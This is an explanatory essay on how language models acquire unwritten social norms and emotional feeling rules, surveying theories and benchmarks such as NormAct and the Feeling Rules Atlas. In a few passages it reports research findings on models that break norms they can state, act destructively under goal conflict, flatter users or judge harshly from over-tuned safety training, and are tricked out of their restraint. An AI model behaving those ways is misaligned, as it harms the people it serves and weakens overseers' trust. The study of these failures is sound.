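# How AI systems learn unwritten social norms and human emotional responses

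## What unwritten norms are and why written rules miss them

A social norm is a shared classification of behavior as acceptable or not, which people uphold by how they respond to violations. Some norms are written down, such as traffic laws and office policies, but many are not. People keep a certain distance when they talk, lower their voices in a hospital ward and notice when a joke has gone too far, but few of them could write down the rules they are following. Psychologists and sociologists have long studied such norms, and engineers now have to as well, because robots and chatbots deal with the public, including people who are upset. To handle an upset person well, a machine needs a kind of judgment that its designers cannot fully spell out. It may also need something that functions like the emotions that accompany this judgment in people.

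Suppose a man comes to the counter of an electricity company. He paid his bill in cash two weeks ago, but the company's records show no payment, and this morning he got a disconnection notice. He is shouting and has just called the clerk a thief. The company handbook has rules for this situation: apologize for the inconvenience, ask for the receipt, and end the conversation if the customer becomes abusive. A clerk could follow all of them and make things much worse. "I apologize for the inconvenience" sounds odd to a man who is about to lose power, and asking for the receipt in the first ten seconds sounds like an accusation.

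A skilled clerk lets the angry customer finish his sentence. She doesn't tell him to calm down or smile at him, though the handbook encourages smiling. She takes "thief" as something people shout when they are frightened about money, so she doesn't invoke the abuse clause. She might invoke it if he leaned over the counter and said the same word quietly to the trainee beside her. She waits until his voice drops before asking about the receipt. If a colleague later asked how she knew when to ask, she would probably say that she could just tell.

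### Norms and sanctions

A sanction is any response that penalizes a violation, from silence or a frown to exclusion. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) also count approval as a sanction, and they say much of a sanction's effect is on bystanders. For example, if someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the remark does nothing to the absent prime minister, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave.

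Their formal version treats a sanction as information. Let *p*(*a* | *c*) be the probability that a person in context *c* does *a*, and let *a*′ be an alternative. A signal *s* from other people is a sanction against *a* if *a* is more likely than *a*′ without it, so that *p*(*a* | *c*) > *p*(*a*′ | *c*), but *a*′ becomes more likely once *s* is part of the context. A sanction need not involve pain or a fine. On this account, people learn from those around them even that a frown means disapproval.

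Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, then define a behavior as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. Under this definition, a family's way of celebrating birthdays is too local to count.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm without mentioning sanctions. In their definition, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Lining up to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. A community could in principle follow a norm so well that nobody ever had to enforce it, and Malle and colleagues would still call it a norm.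 That is reasonable as a definition, but a newcomer who learns by watching, as a machine does, would struggle to tell a norm that nobody enforces from a habit.

An explicit norm is one that people can state as a rule, like a law, a proverb or a line in a clerk's handbook. An implicit norm is one that people follow and enforce without being able to state it precisely. The standard example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Another is when to ask for a receipt.

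### How a rule becomes a reflex

Leibo and colleagues propose an account of how explicit norms become implicit. They model a person as something like a language model, a system that continues patterns. The person takes in a situation and does what someone like them would do in it. Norms can affect this behavior through memory, when the person recalls a rule or an episode and takes it into account. They can also affect it through the network that completes the pattern, whose connection strengths, or weights, hold what the person has absorbed over years. In their running example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save him the apple, she eats the banana. If she instead sees an apple and a plate, she doesn't need to recall a rule to avoid eating the plate.

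Repetition moves a norm from memory into the weights. A new clerk recalls the line in the handbook and applies it with some effort. After several hundred angry customers, she acts without recalling it, so she may not know that she followed a norm, and if somebody asks for her reasons she has to come up with some. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which a distracting mental task removed the signs of rationalization from people's moral judgments but left the judgments in place. They also infer that argument has little effect on an implicit norm. A person who feels a duty to give to the distant poor may reason the duty away by noting that richer people don't give, but is unlikely to reason themselves into standing ten centimeters from a stranger's face.

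Leibo and colleagues contrast their theory with rational-choice accounts, in which people weigh options and pick the one with the highest expected value. They argue that both can explain the same facts but that theirs needs fewer assumptions. That is weaker support than a correct prediction where the rival theory's prediction failed. Their theory also starts with culturally competent adults and explains less about how children become competent. And because they modeled the person on a language model, the similarity between the two isn't evidence that language models acquire norms the way people do. They do cite studies in which language models predict activity in the brain's language network, but understanding language is very different from knowing what behavior a social situation calls for.

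Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, and that reasoning follows, if it comes at all, to persuade other people. The best-known evidence is a story about a college-age brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. In a study that Haidt ran with two colleagues in 2000, only 20 percent of participants accepted the act at first. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out each reason the others gave for objecting, but by the end the share who accepted it had risen only to 32 percent. Many people fell back on some version of "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case, whereas earlier theories had imagined a judge. He was describing how people judge, not recommending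 it, and he noted that following intuitions often produces bad results in public policy.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The 2000 study never appeared in a journal, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reported a failure to replicate it, according to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*. Participants may also have doubted that the act was as harmless as described, in which case they had a reason for their judgment that the interviewer wouldn't accept.

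The main objection to the theory itself comes from Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, and it has two parts. The first is that deliberate thought can intervene before a judgment forms. Fine cites an experiment in which researchers got people thinking about positive or negative personality traits and then had them judge a stranger. Most people's impressions shifted toward those traits. People with a motive to be accurate resisted this influence, but not when they also had to rehearse a string of digits. Since resisting took attention, it looks like a product of deliberate reasoning. These are studies of first impressions and stereotypes, so they may not apply to judgments about incest, but they are fairly close to the case of a clerk deciding what sort of man is shouting at her.

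A quick judgment may also be old reasoning that practice has made automatic, which fits the theory of Leibo and colleagues rather well. If Haidt is right, people's explanations for their reactions are mostly advocacy, and a machine that learns from them learns advocacy, whereas some of those explanations describe where the reaction came from if Fine is right. The experiments favor a mixture of the two accounts but don't settle the proportions.

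### What the wording leaves out

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, collect cases that suggest even a very long handbook would not solve the problem. Drivers wait at a red light, but they don't wait forever at a broken one that never turns green, and they go when a police officer waves them through. A passenger who offers an elderly person a seat has to get up, because saying "please, have my seat" and staying in it defeats the purpose of the offer. Shoppers wait their turn to pay, but not during a fire alarm. People don't normally mention these limits when they state the rules, and competent adults rarely need to be told about them.

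Arnold and Scheutz describe a heated discussion in which the moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking and let someone finish. When the moderator later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. He is following the instruction literally, but everyone in the room thinks he is sulking. Arnold and Scheutz observe that people respond to this sort of obedience with rolled eyes and some loss of trust, rather than a reprimand or a fine, because the person has technically done nothing wrong. An AI system that learns only from open punishment would miss these reactions.

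Adding clauses to a rule is of limited help, and a rule that defines the boundary of a shop to the centimeter may work worse than a vague one. Norms also change the settings they apply to. When paramedics carry a patient out of a library through an office and a bookstore, all three places become part of one emergency. People in each make way, except perhaps an electrician in the utility room in the middle of a critical repair to the building's circuits. People work this out on the spot by drawing on the norm's mostly unstated purposes and priorities, which Arnold and Scheutz call its spirit. The clause about abusive customers, for example, presumably exists to protect staff. A clerk who knows that can tell a frightened man from a dangerous one, but she couldn't do so from the wording alone.

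When rules can be bent for good reasons, people can also offer bad ones. Arnold and Scheutz cite Sykes and Matza, sociologists who in 1957 listed five ways delinquents excuse themselves, such as claiming that nobody got hurt. A customer who swears that the last clerk always waived the late fee is trying something similar. Such a customer can try more arguments on a machine that understands the purposes behind norms than on one that only follows written rules.

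### What Malle and colleagues ask of a machine

Normative competence is the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them. Malle and colleagues list six properties of human norms and derive from each a requirement that a machine must meet to have this ability.

The machine has to distinguish norms that prescribe, prohibit or merely permit, because a prescription creates a goal and a prohibition stops the pursuit of one. It has to recognize the context, because most norms are specific to one. When the researchers asked people to name the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms were named for only one scene, so a machine that misreads the scene will get nearly all the norms wrong. It needs estimates of how many people follow each norm and how strongly they demand it. Demand can range from "frowned upon"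 to "forbidden," and Malle and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 for prohibited through 0.5 for optional to 1 for required. When two norms conflict, the machine should break the one with the weaker demand. It also has to organize the norms it stores, probably as a network with the strong, widely shared ones at the center, so that retrieving one norm also retrieves related ones.

Most of this seems right, though the demand about conflicts is weaker than it looks. The clerk must tell the man that the records show no payment, and she must not embarrass him in front of the people in line. If each norm had a number, she could see which to sacrifice. But a good clerk turns the screen so that he can read it himself, which satisfies both norms, and no ranking of norms would have produced that idea.

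Norms are harder to learn than to store. Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence a learner could use, each of them limited. People seldom state norms aloud. Watching what people do reveals little about prohibitions, because when everyone obeys one, the learner never sees it broken. The consequences of an act can help. At the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm, since nobody would choose to wait. To make that inference, though, the learner has to understand what people want. Open disapproval is the clearest sign of a norm, but it is rarest in communities where people behave well, which are the ones a designer would most like a machine to learn from. Praise hardly helps, because nobody gets praised for things like standing in line.

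### Rewards, text and training

Much of this argument took shape when researchers expected capable machines to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score comes from a reward function, which a designer can write by hand or a program can infer from human behavior by working out what goals would explain it. Malle and colleagues object that a program inferring rewards from a classroom would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules the pupils follow. They also object that a system trained on rewards learns only which action is best, and has no norms that it could cite as reasons or recognize as conflicting.

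Arnold and Scheutz extend the complaint to the method that shaped the first popular chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward function learns from their preferences. They ask how many comparisons it would take to teach a machine what "show her some respect" requires. If both answers are rude, a preference for one teaches the machine little. They offer no experiment to support this argument, and it leaves out most of what a language model has learned before anyone compares its answers.

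That knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training then adjusts its weights to make the one that actually came next more likely. The text covers a large share of what people have written, including many quarrels, apologies and letters of complaint. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using examples, ratings and rewards. Designers can show it good replies to imitate, or let it write its own replies and reinforce those that a reward function scores highly.

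Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use an example from 2016 to show how much pretraining changed. AI safety researchers were then worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away candy wrappers but set aside lost phones. It is easy to reward a robot for a clean room, but rewarding it for cleaning within the limits of common sense looked close to impossible. A language model can already predict that somebody probably wants the phone back, and a user can tell it to act as a human janitor would. When it fails, it tends to do so by departing from its role, as when a user tricks it into dropping its usual restraint.

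This argument is convincing for wrappers and phones, but it less clearly covers the man at the counter, because text records what people said far better than how long they waited before saying it. The complaint that trained systems cannot cite a norm is also outdated, since a language model can recite norms and discuss their conflicts at length. It is fair to ask whether the norm it recites actually produced its behavior, though Haidt would ask the same about the clerk.

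### Feeling rules, and three things a machine might acquire

Norms govern emotions as well as actions. In 1979 the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild gave the name feeling rules to norms about which emotions a person in a given role and setting may feel or show. In *The Managed Heart* (1983) Hochschild described flight attendants whose airline expected warmth of them as part of the job, and bill collectors whose work called for something closer to menace. Hochschild also separated surface acting, in which a worker changes only the outward display, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to bring about the feeling itself. Leibo and colleagues, following the sociologist Erving Goffman, write that roles come with scripts for how to dress, speak and show emotion. At the electricity counter, the rules are stricter for the clerk than for the customer. The customer may shout, up to a point,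 while the clerk may look concerned but not amused and would get in trouble for shouting back.

Saying that a machine has learned to react as a person would can mean that it predicts human reactions or that it acts appropriately. A machine that predicts well can tell that asking an angry man for the receipt now will make him angrier. Pretraining aims at something very like this. Acting appropriately here means not asking him yet. Prediction helps with that but doesn't guarantee it, since a swindler can predict people's reactions and use them to cheat. A trainee following a script may also say the right thing with no idea how the man will react.

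Or the machine might have an internal state that influences its behavior as an emotion would. The clerk's concern, for example, keeps her attention on the man's problem instead of the insult, and guides many small choices that she doesn't consider individually. A functional emotion is behavior modeled on a human under an emotion and driven by internal representations of that emotion. The term doesn't imply that the machine feels anything. Evidence for a functional emotion has to come from inside the model, for example from emotion vectors, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" or "calm." A soothing reply isn't sufficient evidence, because surface acting would sound the same.

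People who deal with the machine will often assume it has the inner state anyway. Arnold and Scheutz warn that a robot that honors the spirit of a norm invites people to credit it with understanding and sensitivity it doesn't have, and that those who rely on this impression risk disappointment and a loss of dignity. They want designers to build machines that have real but limited competence with norms and don't act as if they have more. They leave open how a machine could show a frightened customer the right amount of concern.

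## Measuring the norms a model has absorbed from text

Before teaching a language model any unwritten norms, its designers need to know which ones it already has from pretraining. The obvious test is to ask the model how people would judge a behavior and compare its answer with what people say. Models do very well on that test but much worse on tasks that depend on a norm nobody has mentioned.

### Guessing what Americans find appropriate

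In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) gave models 555 everyday scenarios that combine 37 behaviors, such as arguing, belching, crying and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. Some combinations are odd, like doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. In January 2023, 555 Americans (the matching number seems to be a coincidence) rated how appropriate the behaviors were from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios.

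The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. Their error measure was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an estimate and the human average. For *N* scenarios, with estimates *x*ᵢ and human averages *m*ᵢ:

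MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ|

The researchers calculated the same figure for every participant, treating each person's ratings as estimates of the average. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people. Because people could only give whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it was still more accurate than 553 of them. In August 2025 they repeated the test with newer models. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 percent.

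GPT-4.5 underestimated how acceptable people find reading in church, rating it 2.7 when people rated it about 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the model treated reading as a private distraction from the service, whereas people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, against a human average of 4.0. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but in a movie theater it's the politest way to talk. All four also overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, possibly because kissing is so common in films and novels.

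A few of these errors look more like misreadings of a terse phrase than ignorance of a norm. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points too low, but the three later models came within about a point. Across all 555 scenarios, though, the models tended to err in the same direction (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

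### What an average leaves out

Predicting the average rating better than nearly everyone is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose ten people rate how appropriate it is to cry on a bus, and five say 3 while the other five say 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error and each person is off by two points, even though none of them would have answered 5.

The people in the 2025 study gave their own views, while the models had to guess the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard, since people don't see belching at a job interview as a matter of taste. That is partly right, but it would be fairer to ask people and models the same question.

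*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) compared six models with 320 people at estimating a population's average judgments of everyday norms. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked about the population. Pooling people's estimates made them much more accurate because different people made different mistakes, but pooling several models' estimates barely helped because the models shared their mistakes. Combining estimates from people and models gave the most accurate results.

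The models do know, fairly accurately, how Americans on average judge scenarios a few words long. But "Cry on a bus" doesn't specify who is crying or whether the other passengers know why, so its rating blends all the versions that the raters imagined. Suppose the clerk at the electricity company knew the exact average rating for shouting in a public office. She would know that the man at her counter is breaking a norm, but not whether he is frightened or dangerous, which is what she needs to know. A model with a small average error can also be far off on a single scenario, as the five-point miss on waving shows.

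An average can also hide disagreement. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found enough variation in people's judgments within one culture to reject the idea of a fixed national label for each behavior.

Models are much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies than at predicting norms within one. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. Within a society, the models ranked the scenarios well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But the differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also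 poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33.

How poorly the models did depended on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behavior that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest, cautiously because they had only 15 behaviors, that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind. If so, models that learn from text are best at the norms people write about and weakest on the unstated ones, which newcomers most need help with.

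Asking in the local language helped only modestly. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students, who made up about 70 percent of the survey's respondents, made almost no difference to the poor match.

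### Which mug?

In a rating task, the model is given a behavior and a situation and judges the behavior. In ordinary life, people more often apply norms without being prompted, while doing something else. Suppose somebody in a shared kitchen says, "Can you pass me a mug?" when one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them. The speaker presumably wants the clean one, but if the two people are clearing up after a party, the speaker probably wants a dirty one.

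Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, built a test called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). They wrote 120 short scenes, each with a task, a handful of objects and an ambiguous instruction to a robot. They showed the scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the object that fit the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then expanded these into 9,000 cases by swapping objects and settings. The cases cover seven norms, such as serving with clean dishes and leaving alone anything someone is still using, and two conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard before a dirty item.

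Twelve models picked the expected object about 44 percent of the time on average. Adding a precise description of the scene in a formal logical language barely changed that average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 57 percent with the plain description alone and 60 percent with the formal one added. When the researchers also gave the models a list of the norms, the average rose to 70.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 99.6 percent.

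Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models know little about implicit norms but can follow them once somebody states them. Their human data make this less clear. Pooling the votes they report shows that, even in the 51 scenes that passed the filter, people chose the expected object alone in only about half of their answers and chose it along with other objects in another third. Agreement among people was barely above chance for some norms and slightly below chance for others.

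The human participants could tick several objects, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models' accuracy. Still, when people disagree this much, a model that scores 57 percent may not have a large gap in its knowledge of the norms. The list of norms probably supplied some that the models had overlooked and also clarified which of several reasonable readings the designers had in mind. Only the first effect is evidence of a gap in the models' knowledge. A better test would score a model against the spread of human answers and give credit for asking "Which mug?"

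The choice of models also limits the result. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and most of the others were small open models that the researchers compressed to run on a single graphics card.

### Knowing a norm and following it

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a more demanding version of the problem. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model gets a robot's view and an instruction that mentions only an ordinary goal, then writes a plan of action. In each scene, the model can reach the goal politely or rudely, for example by crossing the road at the crosswalk or cutting straight across. They scored separately whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it respects the norm.

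GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 percent. In almost half the trials (779 of 1,650), they reached the goal but broke the norm. A hint about the general kind of norm, such as "traffic rules," raised compliance to 43.9 percent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 percent. In the private-room scenes, compliance rose from 0.7 percent with no hint to 71.3 percent with the exact rule.

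These models had very likely absorbed the idea of a private room. A further experiment with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that the difficulty lies in picking out the relevant facts. When the researchers gave it five general norms retrieved from NormBank, a large collection of situational norms, compliance rose only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. When they gave it a plain description of the relevant objects and their locations, with no norm included, compliance rose to 67.1 percent. The model could apparently respond appropriately to the facts once someone had pointed them out. But a person chose which facts to include in those descriptions, and making that choice is much of the skill the test is supposed to measure.

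This explains much of the gap between the two kinds of result. Strimling and colleagues named the behavior and the situation in their prompt and asked about appropriateness, so the model didn't have to recognize the situation itself. The clerk, while doing several other things, has to recognize for herself that she is asking a frightened man for his receipt.

Models can recognize a norm and still break it. Even when given the exact rule, the models in NormAct broke it in more than a third of trials. As the hints became more explicit, the share of trials in which models failed to recognize the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 percent, but the share in which they sacrificed the norm for the goal, or the goal for the norm, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent. The exact percentages matter less than this shift, because the scenes are short and synthetic and Zhao and colleagues warn that their norms aren't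 universal.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) calls this second kind of failure the judgment-action gap. To measure it, researchers describe a situation from the outside and ask the model what would be right. Then they put the model in the same situation as the one who acts, and record whether it goes against its own stated judgment. People often do this too, and psychologists have studied it for decades. *Principled Under Pressure* argues that post-training decides whether a model's actions follow its judgment. If that's right, a model could learn every norm it needs from text and still ignore those norms because of its post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap widens sharply once models act autonomously. Models that score well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict or others put pressure on them.

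### The Feeling Rules Atlas

These tests all concern what people do. A machine that deals with upset people also has to account for social norms about what they are allowed to feel, which Hochschild called feeling rules. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of these norms, the Feeling Rules Atlas, and presented it in *Feeling Rules in Language Models* at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

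The dataset consists of 1,320 vignettes that a program assembled from parts. There are six settings: a court, a police stop, a welfare office, a hospital, a school and a workplace. Each has two roles, one with authority and one without, such as caseworker and applicant. Something happens to the person in the vignette, who then feels one of seven emotions, privately or publicly, at one of five intensities from "slightly" to "extremely." The researchers used eleven pairs of event and emotion for each role, excluding implausible ones such as joy at an insult. Multiplying 12 roles, 2 audiences, 5 intensities and 11 pairs gives 1,320.

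A typical vignette might cast the reader as an applicant in a welfare office. A caseworker interrupts the applicant in front of others, and the applicant feels very angry in public. The researchers presented each vignette to a model in two ways.

The explicit question is whether the emotion is socially appropriate. The model must answer "appropriate," "inappropriate" or "depends," with a short reason and a confidence score. The instructions tell it to infer typical social judgments rather than apply its own ideals.

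The implicit probe gives the model a sentence to complete, saying that most people in that setting would consider this feeling to be ___. The researchers compare how probable the model finds "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the missing word. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

*s* = log *p*(acceptable) − log *p*(unacceptable)

A standard formula, the logistic function, turns this into an acceptability between 0 and 1:

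acceptability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.09 and "unacceptable" a probability of 0.30 for the angry applicant. The difference between their logarithms is about −1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.3, the acceptability is 1/(1 + 3.3), or about 0.23, and the implied probability of condemnation is 0.77. If the model had answered "appropriate" to the explicit question, its implicit verdict on this vignette would be harsher than its explicit one.

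The last step finds the intensity at which a feeling becomes unacceptable. The researchers take the five versions of a vignette that differ only in intensity, *i*, numbered 1 to 5. They fit an S-shaped curve to the five scores:

*p*(condemned) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β*i*)))

The threshold is *i* = −α/β, where the curve crosses one half. If the fit for the applicant gave α = −2 and β = 0.8, the threshold would be 2.5, so "somewhat" angry (2) would be acceptable but "moderately" angry (3) would not. At "very" angry (4) the curve gives 0.77, as in the example above.

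For the explicit verdicts, the average threshold ranged from 1.5 for LLaMA to 2.1 for DeepSeek, so on average the models disapproved of anything much beyond "somewhat." That average covers only the cases in which the fitted probability of condemnation crossed one half, which made up 42 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, changing the intensity never changed the verdict. On average, going from "slightly" to "extremely" raised the fitted probability by only 0.15 to 0.24. This is hard to reconcile with a regression in the paper in which each step of intensity adds 0.42 to the probability. Four steps would add 1.68, and a probability can't exceed 1, so that coefficient is either on a different scale or wrong.

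The directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. Models judged emotions more harshly when people showed them in public. They judged anger more leniently and fear more harshly in people with authority.

### The gap between stated and implicit verdicts

Fan and colleagues asked six models the explicit question and also scored four of them on the implicit probe. For those four, the table gives the share of vignettes the model labeled inappropriate, its average implicit score for "unacceptable," and the share of vignettes on which the explicit and implicit verdicts differed.

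| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.592 | 0.612 | 0.168 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.621 | 0.548 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.312 | 0.434 | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek | 0.349 | 0.698 | 0.480 |

When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek directly, it judged about a third of the emotions inappropriate, but it judged about twice as many inappropriate on the implicit probe. Claude's judgments were nearly the same on both measures, while LLaMA's were harsher when it was asked directly. Fan and colleagues call the difference between direct and implicit judgments the endorsement–exposure gap and describe it as a sign of hidden norms. They suggest that a model may tell a user that anger is fine while implicitly judging it inappropriate.

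One reason for doubt is that the explicit question offers "depends" as an answer and the implicit probe doesn't. A model that would have answered "depends" has to favor one side in the probe, and if it tends to favor "unacceptable," a gap appears even without a hidden norm. Figures in the appendix put a limit on this effect. DeepSeek answered "depends" for 15.7 percent of the vignettes. If all of those counted as condemnations, its explicit rate would rise from 0.349 to 0.506, still well short of 0.698. The missing option could therefore explain at most almost half of DeepSeek's gap. It could explain all of Qwen's, since Qwen answered "depends" 16.8 percent of the time and its gap is only 0.122. It can't explain LLaMA's reversal, because counting "depends" as condemnation would widen that gap.

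The wording of the two completions doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers replaced them with "appropriate" and "inappropriate," DeepSeek's implicit score fell only from 0.698 to 0.681.

How the researchers scored each model is a more serious question, because the paper describes the method in more than one way. The main text says they compared the probabilities of the two words, or had the model choose between A and B when its probabilities were unavailable. One appendix says they obtained probabilities for all four models and adjusted them for word length, which the formula in the main text omits. Another says they required the model to output one of the two choices. The printed prompt ends with options A and B.

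Averaging a model's probabilities can give a different score from counting its choices. A model that leans slightly toward "unacceptable" every time might score about 0.55 by the first method but 1 by the second. DeepSeek's implicit score is exactly 1.000 in three of the paper's listed combinations of setting and emotion, which looks more like a count of choices than an average of probabilities. If the scoring method varied between models, it could explain part of the difference between DeepSeek and Claude.

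Even a clean gap between answers to the explicit question and the probe wouldn't show what the models themselves approve of, because both ask what other people would think. The explicit question specifies this in its instructions, and the probe includes the phrase "most people in that setting." A model that answers them differently has made inconsistent predictions about society. That flaw would matter to anyone relying on the model's advice, but it doesn't show that the model secretly disapproves of the user.

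In the human audit, five graduate students in psychology and the social sciences judged 480 of the vignettes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students agreed more about "slightly" and "extremely" (0.68) than about the intensities in between (0.45), where the thresholds tend to fall. Claude's explicit verdicts matched the students' majority verdict 67.1 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's did so 59.2 percent of the time.

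DeepSeek's explicit verdict was more lenient than the students' majority verdict in 32.0 percent of the vignettes and harsher in 8.8 percent. Its stricter implicit verdicts may therefore have been closer to what the students thought, but this is a guess, because Fan and colleagues compared only the explicit verdicts with the students' answers. Five graduate students also poorly represent the people who actually deal with welfare offices and police stops.

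Fan and colleagues link the pattern to how each company trained its model. They suggest that DeepSeek's stated leniency reflects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that LLaMA's stated harshness comes from excessive safety training. They credit Claude's consistency to Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. These explanations are conjecture, because the four models differ in data, size and nearly everything else, and four cases can't separate those influences. Fan and colleagues say that only controlled experiments could. The obvious design would be to post-train a single pretrained model in several ways and run both probes on each version.

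### Newer models

The Atlas included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered only the explicit question. Developers have since released successors to the models it tested. Research in this field often lags behind new releases. Eriksson and colleagues' paper of September 2026 reports results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledges help with the manuscript from the newer GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. The Atlas's rankings are therefore best read as a record of particular models in 2025, though its method would work on any model whose word probabilities a researcher can see.

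The closest newer evidence on emotions comes from *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which compared models, including GPT-5.2, with people on how others react when someone breaks a norm. The closed commercial models expected the violator to feel shame or guilt about as often as people did, though not exactly, while open models expected both too often. For onlookers, the open models overpredicted anger by up to 27 percent and disgust by up to 16 percent. The closed models overpredicted contempt from strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18 percent. Models also expected onlookers to step in more often than people do, and recommended more confrontational responses when asked what someone should do.

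That last error could do harm at a service counter. People often respond to norm violations with small or delayed reactions, or let them pass. A model that expects confrontation would misread the people in line behind the shouting man, most of whom are probably looking at their phones. It might also advise the clerk to be firm with him when she should wait.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. Fan and colleagues note that answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in an open conversation. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative in which people and models each write a free-form solution to a social dilemma, and researchers measure how well the solutions match. This task is closer to the clerk's situation, since she has no set of answers to choose from.

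## Collecting human reactions as training data

Models do worst on norms that people follow without writing about them, and more text is unlikely to fix that. A designer could instead collect people's reactions to social situations and train a model on those. The designer has to decide whose reactions to record and how to label them, and those decisions shape what the model learns.

### The EthicsNet challenge

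In June 2018 the non-profit EthicsNet asked the public how to build a dataset of kind behavior. Its model was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labeled pictures that had helped computers learn to recognize objects. In an EthicsNet press release (2018), founding chair Nell Watson argued that machines could learn to be kind as children do, but that someone had to supply the "storybook." The contest page, EthicsNet's *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, offered up to $10,000 in prizes. The goal was to make machines behave about as well as a well-raised young child or a friendly dog.

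ImageNet works because nearly everyone calls a photo of a cat a cat, but people agree less about whether someone in a photo is behaving well. *Crowd Ethics* proposed showing a crowd stock photos of everyday life, having people mark each one as ethical or not, and keeping only the photos they agreed on. Its examples include a man washing dirty hands (ethical) and a man stealing a wallet (not ethical). A machine would learn such clear cases from these photos, but the filter removes every case that people judge differently, probably including a man shouting at the electricity company's counter.

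### Filming the audience

In *Facial Expressions of Movie-goers*, Schoots wanted to record people's reactions without asking them for judgments. Schoots reasoned that films are full of instructive social situations because people have long used stories to teach values.

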